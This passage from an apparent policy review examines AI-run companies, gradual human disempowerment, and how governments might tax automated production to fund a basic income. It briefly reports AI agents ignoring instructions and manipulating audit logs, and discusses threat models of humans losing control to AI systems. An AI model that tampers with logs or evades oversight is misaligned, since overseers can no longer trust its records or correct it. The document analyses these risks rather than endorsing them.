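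Registration might also be less effective than Arbel and colleagues hope, because owners can cheaply divide one business into many companies. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026). Suppose an owner's agents could cause $10 million of damage, and the owner divides the business among 100 companies with $100,000 each. If one company causes that much damage, the victims can recover only $100,000 from that company. An owner could avoid a limit on how much land each company may hold in the same way.

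Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this. Zucca would instead add up the liabilities of all companies under common control. A register that named the owners would make that possible, and the state could add up their land in the same way. Zucca also points out that many companies may run on the same AI model, so one defect could cause accidents at all of them at once. The model's developer would therefore have to bear nearly all the losses the companies could not pay.

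A register is also useful only if it is accurate. Fasken notes reports of AI agents ignoring instructions and manipulating audit logs, and asks how officials could rely on evidence that an agent may have altered. Credentials that a bank checks for itself should be harder to fake than a log that the agent keeps.

### What happens if AI-run companies gain political influence

Arbel and colleagues rely on politics to handle the remaining danger. People could still vote to ban AI from critical sectors, or to let A-corps grow only as they proved trustworthy. That protection weakens if legislators come to depend on the companies they are supposed to restrain. A 2010 Supreme Court ruling lets American companies spend unlimited sums on political advertising that they do not coordinate with a candidate. A-corps might claim the same right, and even if a law denied it to them, their owners could spend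 the dividends on politics.

Fees and taxes from the companies Delaware registers bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada are competing for the business. According to Fasken, Patibanda-Sanchez has indicated that revenue from AICs is part of the reason for the proposal. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that state representative Frank Burns sees the proposal as a way to raise money by selling a "liability shield". In WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, Patibanda-Sanchez denies trying to shield anyone and says the aim is to define where liability falls. Whatever the motive, a state that relied on AICs for its budget would find it hard to tax them heavily, because they could register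 elsewhere.

Attempts to restrict AI ownership have also met resistance, even before any AI-run company had a fortune of its own to protect. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill there, arguing that its unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and deter investment. The White House intervened against another Missouri bill that would deny AI personhood and ban harmful deepfake videos, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*.

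Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, conclude that almost any rights for AI systems, including companies run only by machines, would put humanity on a slippery slope towards losing power. They too want AI systems registered, but would also require human control over them. This requirement would make the system safer if the people in charge had the time and knowledge to overrule the machines, but would add little protection if they merely signed what an agent had decided.

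Registration could support a ban on land sales. The register could record that an agent has no authority to buy homes, so any attempt to buy one would fail. It could also show who owns the companies that lobby against the ban. But if the ban, the register and the tax on A-corps were all ordinary laws, a legislature under enough pressure could repeal them by a simple majority.

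## The view that no guarantee lasts once people are not needed

A simple majority could cut a basic income or spend a public fund on something else, just as it could repeal a ban on land sales. Pessimists think that governments look after their people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end that need. They mostly accept that there would be enough money for everybody, but doubt that anyone with power would have a lasting reason to share it.

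### How being needed protects people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they break down if people do too badly. The paper suggests that this dependence may protect people more than voting does, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

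Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it because they need to earn a living, and customers can pay for it because they earn a living too. If machines did all this work, the money would no longer go to workers, and fewer people could afford the coffee.

Governments need people's taxes, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They also need police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd and may turn against a government that mistreats their families. Both reasons to treat people well would weaken if AI systems earned most of the country's income, watched for unrest and operated the weapons. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, people might be unable to challenge it without help from another AI.

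Culture shapes what voters and officials think people deserve. In the past, a community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to lose out to its rivals, which limited the harm such ideas could do. If a society today came to believe that people who produce nothing deserve nothing, its employers would eventually run short of healthy, educated workers. In a fully automated economy, employers wouldn't need those workers, so the belief wouldn't hurt them, and AI systems could spread it faster than people learned to resist it.

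When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep in others, even without a plot by AI systems or their owners. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win rules that let them replace more.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore see a danger in redistribution itself. Taxpayers have some influence over a government because it needs their money. If the government taxed machines instead and sent everyone a payment, people would depend on the state for income, and the state would have less reason to listen to them because it no longer needed their taxes.

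People might lose their influence but keep a decent income, perhaps from a UBI. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economy was rich. An income floor could exist under relative disempowerment, but only for as long as those in control chose to keep it.

### Why investing in people would stop paying

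Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people either because people bring in taxes or profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power through elections or revolt.

Suppose a government spends $195,000 on 13 years of school for a child, who then pays $10,000 a year more in tax over a 40-year career. The government gets back $400,000, but it would get back nothing if machines did all the work. Many parents would still want a human teacher, but Drago and Laine argue that the state would no longer have a financial reason to fund the school.

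Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded mainly by oil, known as a rentier state, has little financial reason to develop its people's skills. They expect AI to have a stronger effect because oil can run out, which gives rulers a reason to build up other industries, and because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

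But money cannot be the whole explanation, because governments already pay pensions to people who will never work again. Pensioners vote, and most younger voters expect to become pensioners. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people can keep their political power after losing their economic value. Drago and Laine think this is probably possible only in a democracy.

### How a payment could shrink

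A hypothetical country raises $1 trillion a year in tax. Half of it comes from 50 million workers who pay $10,000 each, so losing one of them would barely affect revenue. After full automation, five AI companies pay $120 billion each, which together makes up 60 per cent of the total. If one of them threatens to move abroad, the government risks losing 12 per cent of its revenue.

The company can weaken the basic income without asking the government to abolish it. If it demands lower taxes, the finance minister can cover the cost by freezing the payment, and nobody has to vote for a cut. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a payment frozen at $16,000 will buy only as much after ten years as $11,900 buys today.

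The government might then save more money by adding conditions. It could first exclude people who spend long periods abroad, as the Marshall Islands has done, and later people with criminal convictions, including convictions for taking part in an illegal protest. The risk of losing the payment would discourage people with no other income from joining such protests.

Workers can strike in response to such cuts. If all 50 million stayed at home for a day, employers would lose a day's output and the treasury would lose about $2 billion in tax. People without jobs can't strike, but they could still vote and protest. They could also switch off machines if they owned the kill switches that Trammell and Ho imagine.

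No government yet relies on a handful of AI companies for most of its revenue, so this path is a prediction. Its weakest step is probably the threat to leave, because data centres are hard to move and a tax based on local sales would still apply after a company moved its headquarters. A company would have more leverage if the government also used the company's AI to collect taxes and run the army.

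### Intent, competition and inattention

People could lose their payments because someone wants to take the money, because competition puts the generous at a disadvantage, or because of neglect. Accounts of this danger often merge these causes, but each needs a different remedy.

Rulers or owners might intend to keep the money for themselves. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who expect the rulers of oil states to take as much as they can without endangering their own rule. AI could also give a ruler new allies. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) suggests that China's support for AI companies aligned with Xi Jinping's priorities may be creating an elite that depends on him, which would give him more freedom in dealing with the old elite. Kaire is unsure how far this has gone. Courts, elections and a free press are the usual defences against rulers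 who want to enrich themselves.

Power can also build up before anyone plans to misuse it. Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that power has become concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident".

Competition could force leaders to cut payments they would rather keep. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and each percentage point of output that a country reinvests adds half a point to its growth rate. One reinvests 30 per cent and grows by 15 per cent a year. The other spends more on its people, reinvests 20 per cent and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years, the more generous country's economy is about 41 per cent the size of its rival's, and it may struggle to defend itself.

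Drago and Laine draw here on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues about how technology limits the kinds of society that can survive. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. If AI favours states that spend little on their people, generous governments could protect themselves by agreeing with their rivals on a minimum payment to citizens, though each government would be tempted to cheat.

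The cost of a guaranteed payment depends on how it grows. A payment fixed at the US poverty line would take under 2 per cent of output once the economy had grown tenfold. In the example of the two countries, spending that much would reduce growth by less than one percentage point. Competition is therefore a serious threat to a payment that keeps pace with output, but a much smaller threat to a bare minimum in a very rich economy.

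A payment can lose value through neglect, even when nobody gains from its decline. If it rises only when legislators vote to raise it, inflation erodes it every year they don't. Automatic indexation would largely solve this.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once AI systems allocate resources, institutions may come to treat human deliberation as a slow and expensive step, and remove it. Suppose an automated benefits system wrongly cuts off 1 per cent of its 50 million recipients, and officials no longer hear appeals. Half a million people would have no income and nobody to complain to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, and traces a path from widespread automation to people being unable to afford to survive.

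### What pessimists recommend

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they and others suggest ways to slow it or make it less likely.

One response is to secure guarantees while governments still need workers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models a ruling elite that shares income because it fears revolt. In the model, the elite's promises are not credible once the threat has passed, unless it turns them into something more lasting, such as the vote or a constitutional right. The paper's example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party that was competing for workers' support.

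Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, or a sovereign wealth fund that must pay out a set percentage to citizens. But people may not demand such guarantees in time. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so workers would feel the least need for guarantees while they had the most leverage to demand them.

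Guarantees may also fail if governments later gain nothing from keeping them. Drago and Laine accept that institutions alone will not be stable, so they want people to remain economically useful for as long as possible. Instead of agents that replace workers, they favour tools that make workers more productive, such as programming assistants that leave a person in charge or augmented-reality displays that advise people as they work. They would also retrain people for tasks that AI still does badly. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, summarises a related argument by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. He warns of a "Turing trap", in which human-like AI encourages employers to replace people instead of helping them, which reduces people's bargaining power.

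Ryan Greenblatt, in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), doubts that better tools would delay the replacement of people by much. Companies already have huge incentives to build these tools, and building them may also speed up progress on AI that replaces people. Laine replied that the race to build human-replacing agents results much more from culture and chance than people assume, so developers could still choose a different path.

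The time available also looks shorter than when Drago and Laine were writing. They calculated from METR's data that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2026 METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in less than ten months, though at 50 rather than 80 per cent reliability.

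Drago and Laine also want to spread control of AI through open models, cheaper hardware and agents loyal to individual users. Each agent would earn money for its user, and the state would tax the user's income. AI systems could not own assets or sit on company boards. Greenblatt thinks open models will struggle to compete and could be dangerous, and would instead require AI companies to let outside firms adapt their models. These firms would compete to offer the AI most loyal to its user.

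A loyal agent would earn its user a living only if it had something scarce to sell, because competition among similar agents would reduce their earnings to little more than their running costs. Drago and Laine expect users' judgement, taste and local knowledge to make their agents' work valuable. That is plausible for an experienced shopkeeper, but less so for someone who has never had a job.

Spreading AI widely could also help someone make a biological weapon. Drago and Laine fear that governments would respond to such a disaster by taking control of AI, which would concentrate power further. Their plan therefore begins with defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for new diseases.

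They recommend strengthening democracy through campaign finance reform, better anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures fast enough to restrain a government that uses AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and countries that reject the limits might become the most powerful.

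### Would votes, loyal AI or cooperation be enough?

People keep their vote when they lose their job. If most adults lived on a basic income, a party that wanted to cut it would have to persuade most voters to make themselves poorer, which even a very rich company might find difficult.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians came to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. A government that no longer needed people's cooperation would also lose less by restricting their rights. The vote is already insecure in much of the world. The V-Dem Project, which measures democracy, estimates that 41 per cent of people live in countries becoming more authoritarian, according to the introduction to the interview with Kaire.

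*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers extended the vote, and finds more evidence that they did so because they needed mass armies and educated workers than because they feared revolt. Automation would weaken both needs, although taking the vote away may be harder than never granting it.

Greenblatt has more faith in loyal AI, and thinks that giving everyone a capable AI representative early enough would resolve most of the problem. These representatives could invest people's savings well and warn them when voters were losing control of a democracy.

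Kulveit (2025) replies in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states would also have AI representatives, which would be more powerful and better at working together. One person can sometimes outwit a large company today because both rely on human brains, but a cheap personal AI would probably lose to the best one a company could afford. Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would still need a state committed to protecting them.

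A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised the simpler problem that a worker with no assets or useful skills has nothing for a representative to bargain with. The representative could still help that worker to vote, organise or bring a lawsuit, so it would be worth much more where elections and courts still worked.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that leaders could cooperate to avoid the worst outcomes. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep its agreements. Truthful AI advisers could also warn them of the danger. Because the change would be gradual, people could respond to problems as they appeared. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even with aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a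 catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is little comfort to people without capital. Davidson accepts that a few owners, executives and officials might end up with power. They could cooperate to protect their own positions without protecting anyone else's income. Drago and Laine also expect AI to replace workers before it provides much better ways to cooperate.

Waiting for problems to appear also has a drawback. While only a tenth of workers have lost their jobs, the rest can still strike but may see no reason to. By the time nine-tenths have lost their jobs, most people want a guarantee, but few have any work to withhold.

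### Which claims evidence can test

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies provided similar shares, governments would depend much less on people's work. But a country that taxed those companies to fund a generous basic income would show the same change, so researchers would also need to track the payment's real value and who qualifies for it.

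Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how far these systems have taken over courts and security forces, and how complex legislation has become. These measures could show people losing influence before anyone cut their income. Researchers can also check whether countries with generous benefits lose investment to their rivals, and whether governments that need little from their people neglect them, as some oil states have done and others have not.

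*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while some essential tasks still needed people, the workers doing them would keep considerable leverage. Rapid progress in 2026 makes an early halt look less likely, but robots may take longer than software to replace people.

The central claim is harder to test because no state has ever been able to do without people. Oil states can show what happens when a government needs its people less, but a government that did not need them at all might behave differently.

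## Can governments raise the money from automated production?

An economy can produce plenty for everyone while its government collects too little revenue to support them. How much a government could raise from automated production depends on capital's share of national income and on how heavily it could tax that share before owners moved their profits abroad.

### A basic income paid from AI profits

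In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to become before its profits could pay for a UBI without new taxes or new kinds of work. Each American adult would receive $12,000 a year, which is three-quarters of the one-person poverty line, and children would receive nothing. The payments would cost about 11 per cent of GDP.

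In this model machines do a fixed share of tasks and people do the rest. The productivity of AI relative to earlier automation is γ (gamma). Profits cover the payment once γ reaches:

γ* = [b / (Θ × (1 − c) × a^(1−ρ) × A^ρ × κ^ρ)]^σ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Cost of the payment as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Share of AI capital income that goes to the public, through tax or ownership | 0.145 |
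| c | Share of that income lost to running, training and overseeing AI | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| a | Share of tasks that machines do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily automated tasks can replace human ones in production | 0.66 |
| ρ | (σ − 1)/σ | −0.52 |
| A | General productivity, with 2017 as 1 | 1.07 |
| κ | Capital stock divided by a year's output | about 3.3 |

The terms in a, A and κ multiply to about 0.14. If costs take half the income, the formula gives [0.11 / (0.145 × 0.5 × 0.14)]^0.66, or about 5. Nayebi's main result is that AI must be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. Raising the public share from about 15 to 33 per cent lowers this threshold to about three times.

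AI's productivity would reach the threshold by about 2028 if it doubled every year from 2025, or by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years. Nayebi bases this range on measures such as the length of software tasks that AI can complete and the speed of chips, neither of which shows how productive machines are across the whole economy.

A more basic problem is that the budget requires capital to earn more than the whole of national income, which is impossible. A government that takes 14.5 per cent of capital income and loses half of that revenue to costs keeps 7.25 per cent of capital income. To raise 11 per cent of GDP, it would need capital income equal to 152 per cent of GDP. Capital's share can pass 100 per cent in the formula because Nayebi holds the ratio of capital to output constant as AI improves.

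Nayebi also models better AI in an odd way, by increasing the weight of automated tasks in production instead of letting each machine produce more. With the same capital and labour, this reduces output. For example, with half of the tasks automated, one unit each of capital and labour, and σ equal to one half, doubling γ cuts output from 2 to 0.8. If each machine produced more instead, capital's share would fall because of Baumol's cost disease. The figure of five to six times is therefore a poor guide to when AI could fund a UBI.

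A simpler condition holds in any economy:

Capital share needed = payment's share of GDP / public take

The public take is the fraction of capital income that reaches the state. The table applies this fraction to Nayebi's payment and to paying every US resident the one-person poverty line, which would cost 16.5 per cent of GDP. Any figure above 100 per cent is impossible.

| Public take | Capital share needed for 11% of GDP | The same, if costs absorb half the revenue | Capital share needed for 16.5% of GDP | The same, if costs absorb half the revenue |
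|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 73% | 147% | 110% | 220% |
| 33% | 33% | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 22% | 44% | 33% | 66% |

Governments with a 33 per cent take could fund Nayebi's payment if capital's share of income were roughly what it is in America today and costs were low. With a 15 per cent take, they could do so only if most income already went to capital.

The assumption that costs take half the revenue is probably too pessimistic. Nayebi relies partly on an estimate that OpenAI keeps about 40 per cent of its sales after direct costs. But much of the other 60 per cent pays for computing, which gives data centre owners income that the government can also tax. Replacing worn-out chips is a real cost to the economy, so the right figure lies between the columns.

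### Why monopoly would not help much

Nayebi also finds that monopoly makes a UBI easier to fund, because a company without competitors earns larger profits for the state to tax. In the model, pure profit as a share of GDP equals an index of market concentration divided by the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to prices. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.2 for five firms of equal size. Nayebi sets the elasticity at 1, so five firms' profits would be 20 per cent of GDP. A monopoly's profits would be all of GDP, leaving nothing for wages or the ordinary return on capital.

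A monopolist's extra profit comes largely from its customers. If it raises a household's yearly bills by $100, a 15 per cent profit tax recovers $15. The household is still $85 worse off, even if the state gives it the full $15. People living on a fixed payment would do better with competition and lower prices, unless the state took nearly all of the profit.

### How much of capital income the state can take

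In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) also estimate that the US government would collect about 15 per cent of the extra capital income from AI. They assume that half of this income comes from new investments that earn just enough to cover their financing costs. Federal taxes take about 10 per cent of that half, partly because the rate on equipment is only about 6 per cent. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits. Companies pay 21 per cent on this income and shareholders pay an effective 9 per cent on the remainder, for a combined rate of 28 per cent. The average across the two halves is 19 per cent, which they reduce to 15 to allow for evasion.

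Restoring the 35 per cent corporate tax rate that applied until 2017 would raise the 28 per cent to about 41. If the rate on new investment stayed at 10 per cent, the government would still collect only about 20 per cent overall after evasion. To reach 33 per cent, it would also have to tax new equipment much more heavily, including the chips and robots that produce the income.

The low tax rate on capital can greatly reduce how much public finances gain from AI. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI raises annual productivity growth by one percentage point, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 49 per cent of GDP than it would otherwise be. If the same people received the extra income as a mixture of wages and profits, and paid their usual average tax rate of 25.9 per cent, debt would be lower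 by 94 per cent of GDP.

Growth alone does little to increase the government's share of income. Dynan and colleagues cite a projection that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise federal revenue by only 0.14 per cent of GDP after 30 years. The budget improves mainly because spending grows more slowly than incomes.

A government that pays a UBI also has to fund the rest of its budget. If capital earned all of national income and the state took 15 per cent, Nayebi's payment would leave 4 per cent of GDP for everything else. In 2025, defence and the other programmes that Congress funds year by year cost 6.1 per cent of GDP, excluding pensions, most health spending and interest on the debt.

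Basic Income Earth Network's *The MOSAIC Model for Universal High Income* (2026) is more hopeful and estimates that capturing about a quarter of the gains from AI would fund a lower-middle-class income floor and end poverty, even with very high unemployment. This is plausible only if the gains are large. For a quarter of the gains to pay everyone an income at the US poverty line, AI would have to increase output by 66 per cent. If the payment had to grow in line with GDP, output would have to nearly triple.

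### Taxing capital, consumption, land or energy

| Tax on | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Revenue grows as machines replace workers | Owners may invest less or move abroad |
| Consumption | Does not discourage saving | Misses output that goes into building more machines |
| Land | Owners cannot move it or hide it | Land earns a small share of income |
| Energy | Meters already measure its use | It also raises households' bills |
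| AI use | Raises money where the customers live | Revenue may fall as AI gets cheaper |

Growiec and colleagues find that capital taxes can reduce income inequality at every stage of automation if the payments they fund rise with capital income. But when the return on savings is taxed every year, the loss compounds. At a return of 10 per cent, $1 grows to $6.73 in 20 years. A 33 per cent tax cuts the return to 6.7 per cent, and the dollar grows to $3.66. Someone who waits 20 years to spend it has 46 per cent less, while someone who spends it immediately loses nothing.

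A constant tax on consumption takes the same proportion whenever people spend, so it gives them no reason to save less. This is a large part of Korinek and Lockwood's case for taxing consumption first, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They describe an early stage in which wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces. According to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Korinek and Lockwood put the most that a government could then collect from wages, as a share of GDP, at:

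(1 − α) / (1 + e × (1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and e measures how far the taxable labour base responds to tax. If e is 1, the limit falls from 35 per cent of GDP to under 6 per cent as capital's share rises from 47 to 94 per cent. A consumption tax avoids this problem because people pay it whether their money comes from wages, dividends or a UBI. It also reaches unspent fortunes that owners made before the government acted.

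The poor spend nearly all their income, so a flat consumption tax takes a larger share of income from them than from the rich. If shops added a 20 per cent tax to prices, a payment of $15,960 would buy only what $13,300 buys now. The government could raise the payment to compensate or, as Dynan and colleagues describe, exempt a moderate amount of spending from the tax.

Consumption taxes can't raise enough money if people consume too little of the economy's output. If households spend two-thirds of GDP, a tax of about 25 per cent on their spending raises 16.5 per cent of GDP. If household spending falls to a tenth of GDP because the rest goes into new chips and robots, the rate would have to be 165 per cent to raise the same share. This could happen if AI systems used output for their own purposes, in which case Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing capital directly. It could also happen if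 human owners reinvested almost everything. The owners might eventually spend the money, but people without jobs would need support before then.

Land is attractive to tax because owners can't move it abroad and the tax does not reduce the amount of land available. But natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, according to figures that Growiec and colleagues cite, so even a tax that took all of that share would not fund Nayebi's payment. Assessors would also have to separate the value of a site from the value of the data centre on it.

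Energy taxes are easy to administer because electricity companies already meter their customers, and a carbon tax would also reduce pollution. Today, energy taxes could not fund a floor on their own. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, raising $5.46 trillion a year would require taxing about 55 trillion kilowatt-hours, more electricity than the world generates. Revenue would grow with the number of machines, but more efficient chips would reduce it.

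### Would a tax on AI use last?

Irwin and colleagues favour a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies often charge by the number of tokens a customer uses. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. They would tax tokens in the country where the customer uses them, exempt small AI companies, and possibly delay the tax until AI profits were very large.

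Companies would have an incentive to under-report. They could split the same text into different numbers of tokens, secretly switch to a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud computing companies check the reports against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway has used standard values to tax oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Only inspection would work at present, because the other two methods have unsolved technical problems.

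A company could avoid these checks by running a free, open model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. The tax would then be a much larger project than adding a charge to a bill.

The proposal also leaves out much of automated production. To avoid discouraging investment, it would tax only final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. A bank that replaced 10,000 clerks with agents would not pay the tax, while a person who asked an assistant to plan a holiday would. Extending the tax to businesses would cover these uses, but it would raise businesses' costs and discourage some useful automation.

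Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to become less effective over time. At first, a token tax could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because ownership of AI software is so concentrated. But they expect software's share of income to shrink towards zero as AI becomes abundant. If the price of a task fell from $1 to 1 cent, a 10 per cent tax on it would raise a tenth of a cent instead of 10 cents, and people would have to use 100 times as much AI to keep revenue the same.

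Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a more stable tax base than computing operations. If a company finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, a tax on computation raises half as much, but the number of tokens is unchanged. However, they propose to tax the price of tokens rather than their number, so their tax also raises less if competition forces the company to pass on its savings through lower prices.

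Growiec and colleagues may still be too pessimistic, because they treat software and hardware as separate tax bases. A customer's bill for tokens covers the use of chips as well as the software company's profit. If chips became the scarce input, the bill would include part of their value, so a token tax would partly be a tax on hardware. It would miss machines whose owners don't sell the output by the token, such as factory robots. A token tax could bring in early revenue, but a permanent floor would need a broader tax on capital.

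### Stopping profits and machines from leaving

Companies can move profits abroad without moving any machines. A company might sell $100 million of AI services in a country and have $40 million of real costs. A 33 per cent tax on its $60 million profit would raise $19.8 million. But the company could transfer ownership of its model to a subsidiary in a tax haven and pay that subsidiary $55 million a year to use it. It would then report a profit of $5 million and owe $1.65 million in tax.

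Data centres and factories are much harder to move. If hardware came to earn most of the income, as Growiec and colleagues expect, governments could tax machines where they stand instead of relying on the profits that companies report. But owners could still build their next data centre elsewhere. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so a country with unusually high taxes could lose much of its tax base as owners replaced old machines with new ones abroad.

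An international agreement on minimum rates would remove most of the reason to leave, but each government gains by undercutting the others. A small country that taxes $10 billion of profits at 33 per cent collects $3.3 billion. If cutting its rate to 10 per cent attracts another $90 billion of profits, it collects $10 billion. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models a world economy with several regions to study such effects. Growiec and colleagues cite it in arguing that a UBI would probably require international coordination.

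A country can do more by itself by taxing companies according to where they sell. If a company makes $10 billion in profit worldwide and a fifth of its sales are in one country, that country can tax $2 billion of the profit, however the company divides it among subsidiaries. But this method favours countries whose residents have money to spend. A robot-run mine that sold everything to foreign factories would owe nothing where it operated, so governments would also need taxes on local land and machines.

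Dynan and colleagues point out that public shareholding makes tax avoidance less damaging, because companies avoid tax to have more for their shareholders, and the state would be one of them. The company with the tax haven subsidiary saves about $18 million. A state that owned 15 per cent of its shares would be entitled to about $2.7 million of that if the company paid it out. The state has to get the shares first, by buying them or by requiring companies to hand them over, as in the Sanders bill. Buying them with borrowed money would be a gamble on share prices. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest purchases now, or passing a law that requires purchases to begin once capital's share of income crosses a set level.

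Governments may be able to raise taxes on the rich somewhat before departures cancel the gain. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that billionaires in California paid state income tax worth only 0.2 per cent of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025. The same researchers think a permanent wealth tax could raise substantial revenue for the state even after some billionaires moved away. This forecast comes from economists who support such a tax.

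### Selling permits for chips and robots

Governments could instead charge companies before they build the machines. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project also known as Plan A, recommends this as part of a US-China agreement to slow AI. The two countries would limit how many chips and robots companies could make, confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special economic zones, and auction permits to build, which companies could then trade. The American government would pay most of the proceeds to adults as a "Citizen's Dividend".

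Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to build and will earn $100,000 over its life, in today's money and after running costs. Companies would bid up to $80,000 for a permit to build it. With enough bidders, the state would receive nearly all the profit without having to measure it, and selling 68 million such permits a year would raise enough to pay every American an income at the poverty line. If only two companies bid, they might pay far less. If the state issued enough permits for everyone to build as many robots as they wanted, a permit would be worth nothing.

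Growiec and colleagues regard the plan as equivalent to a capital tax that funds a UBI, but harder to evade because companies pay first. To enforce the deal, inspectors would need records of where nearly all the chips were, and a tax office could use the same records.

However, revenue from building permits depends on continued building. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, Plan A limits growth to one doubling a year. A country with 100 million robots would sell 100 million permits in a year of doubling. If its stock of 200 million then grew by 10 per cent the next year, it would sell only 20 million permits, and the dividend would fall sharply unless the price rose. An annual fee for each working machine would provide steadier income.

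Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts it at $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. The payment is tied to the amount of computing power because the prices of most other goods fall dramatically. The blog's figures include an adjustment for this fall in prices.

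If output doubled every year, a fixed share of it would grow from $25,000 to only $100,000 in two years. The rest of the increase to $1.6 million would have to come from a growing share of output or from the adjustment for falling prices. A basic living standard doesn't depend on reaching $1.6 million, since even $25,000 is well above the current poverty line.

A bigger concern is whether the agreement would last, if it happened at all. Its designers put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, while the American and Russian treaties on nuclear arms lasted decades before lapsing. If Plan A collapsed, countries would have little reason to keep limiting construction, and permits would lose much of their value. Kokotajlo also wants countries to destroy the data centres built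 under the deal if that happens, so that nobody could use them to race ahead. By then only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs, and the rest would lose much of their income because the equipment that produced it would be gone.

### Countries without AI companies

A country that hosts neither AI companies nor many data centres can't tax their profits directly. Most of those profits would be in the United States and China. *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* points out that the United States is the country that can tax the main AI companies or take stakes in them, and describes the politics of American foreign aid as "unbelievably bleak".

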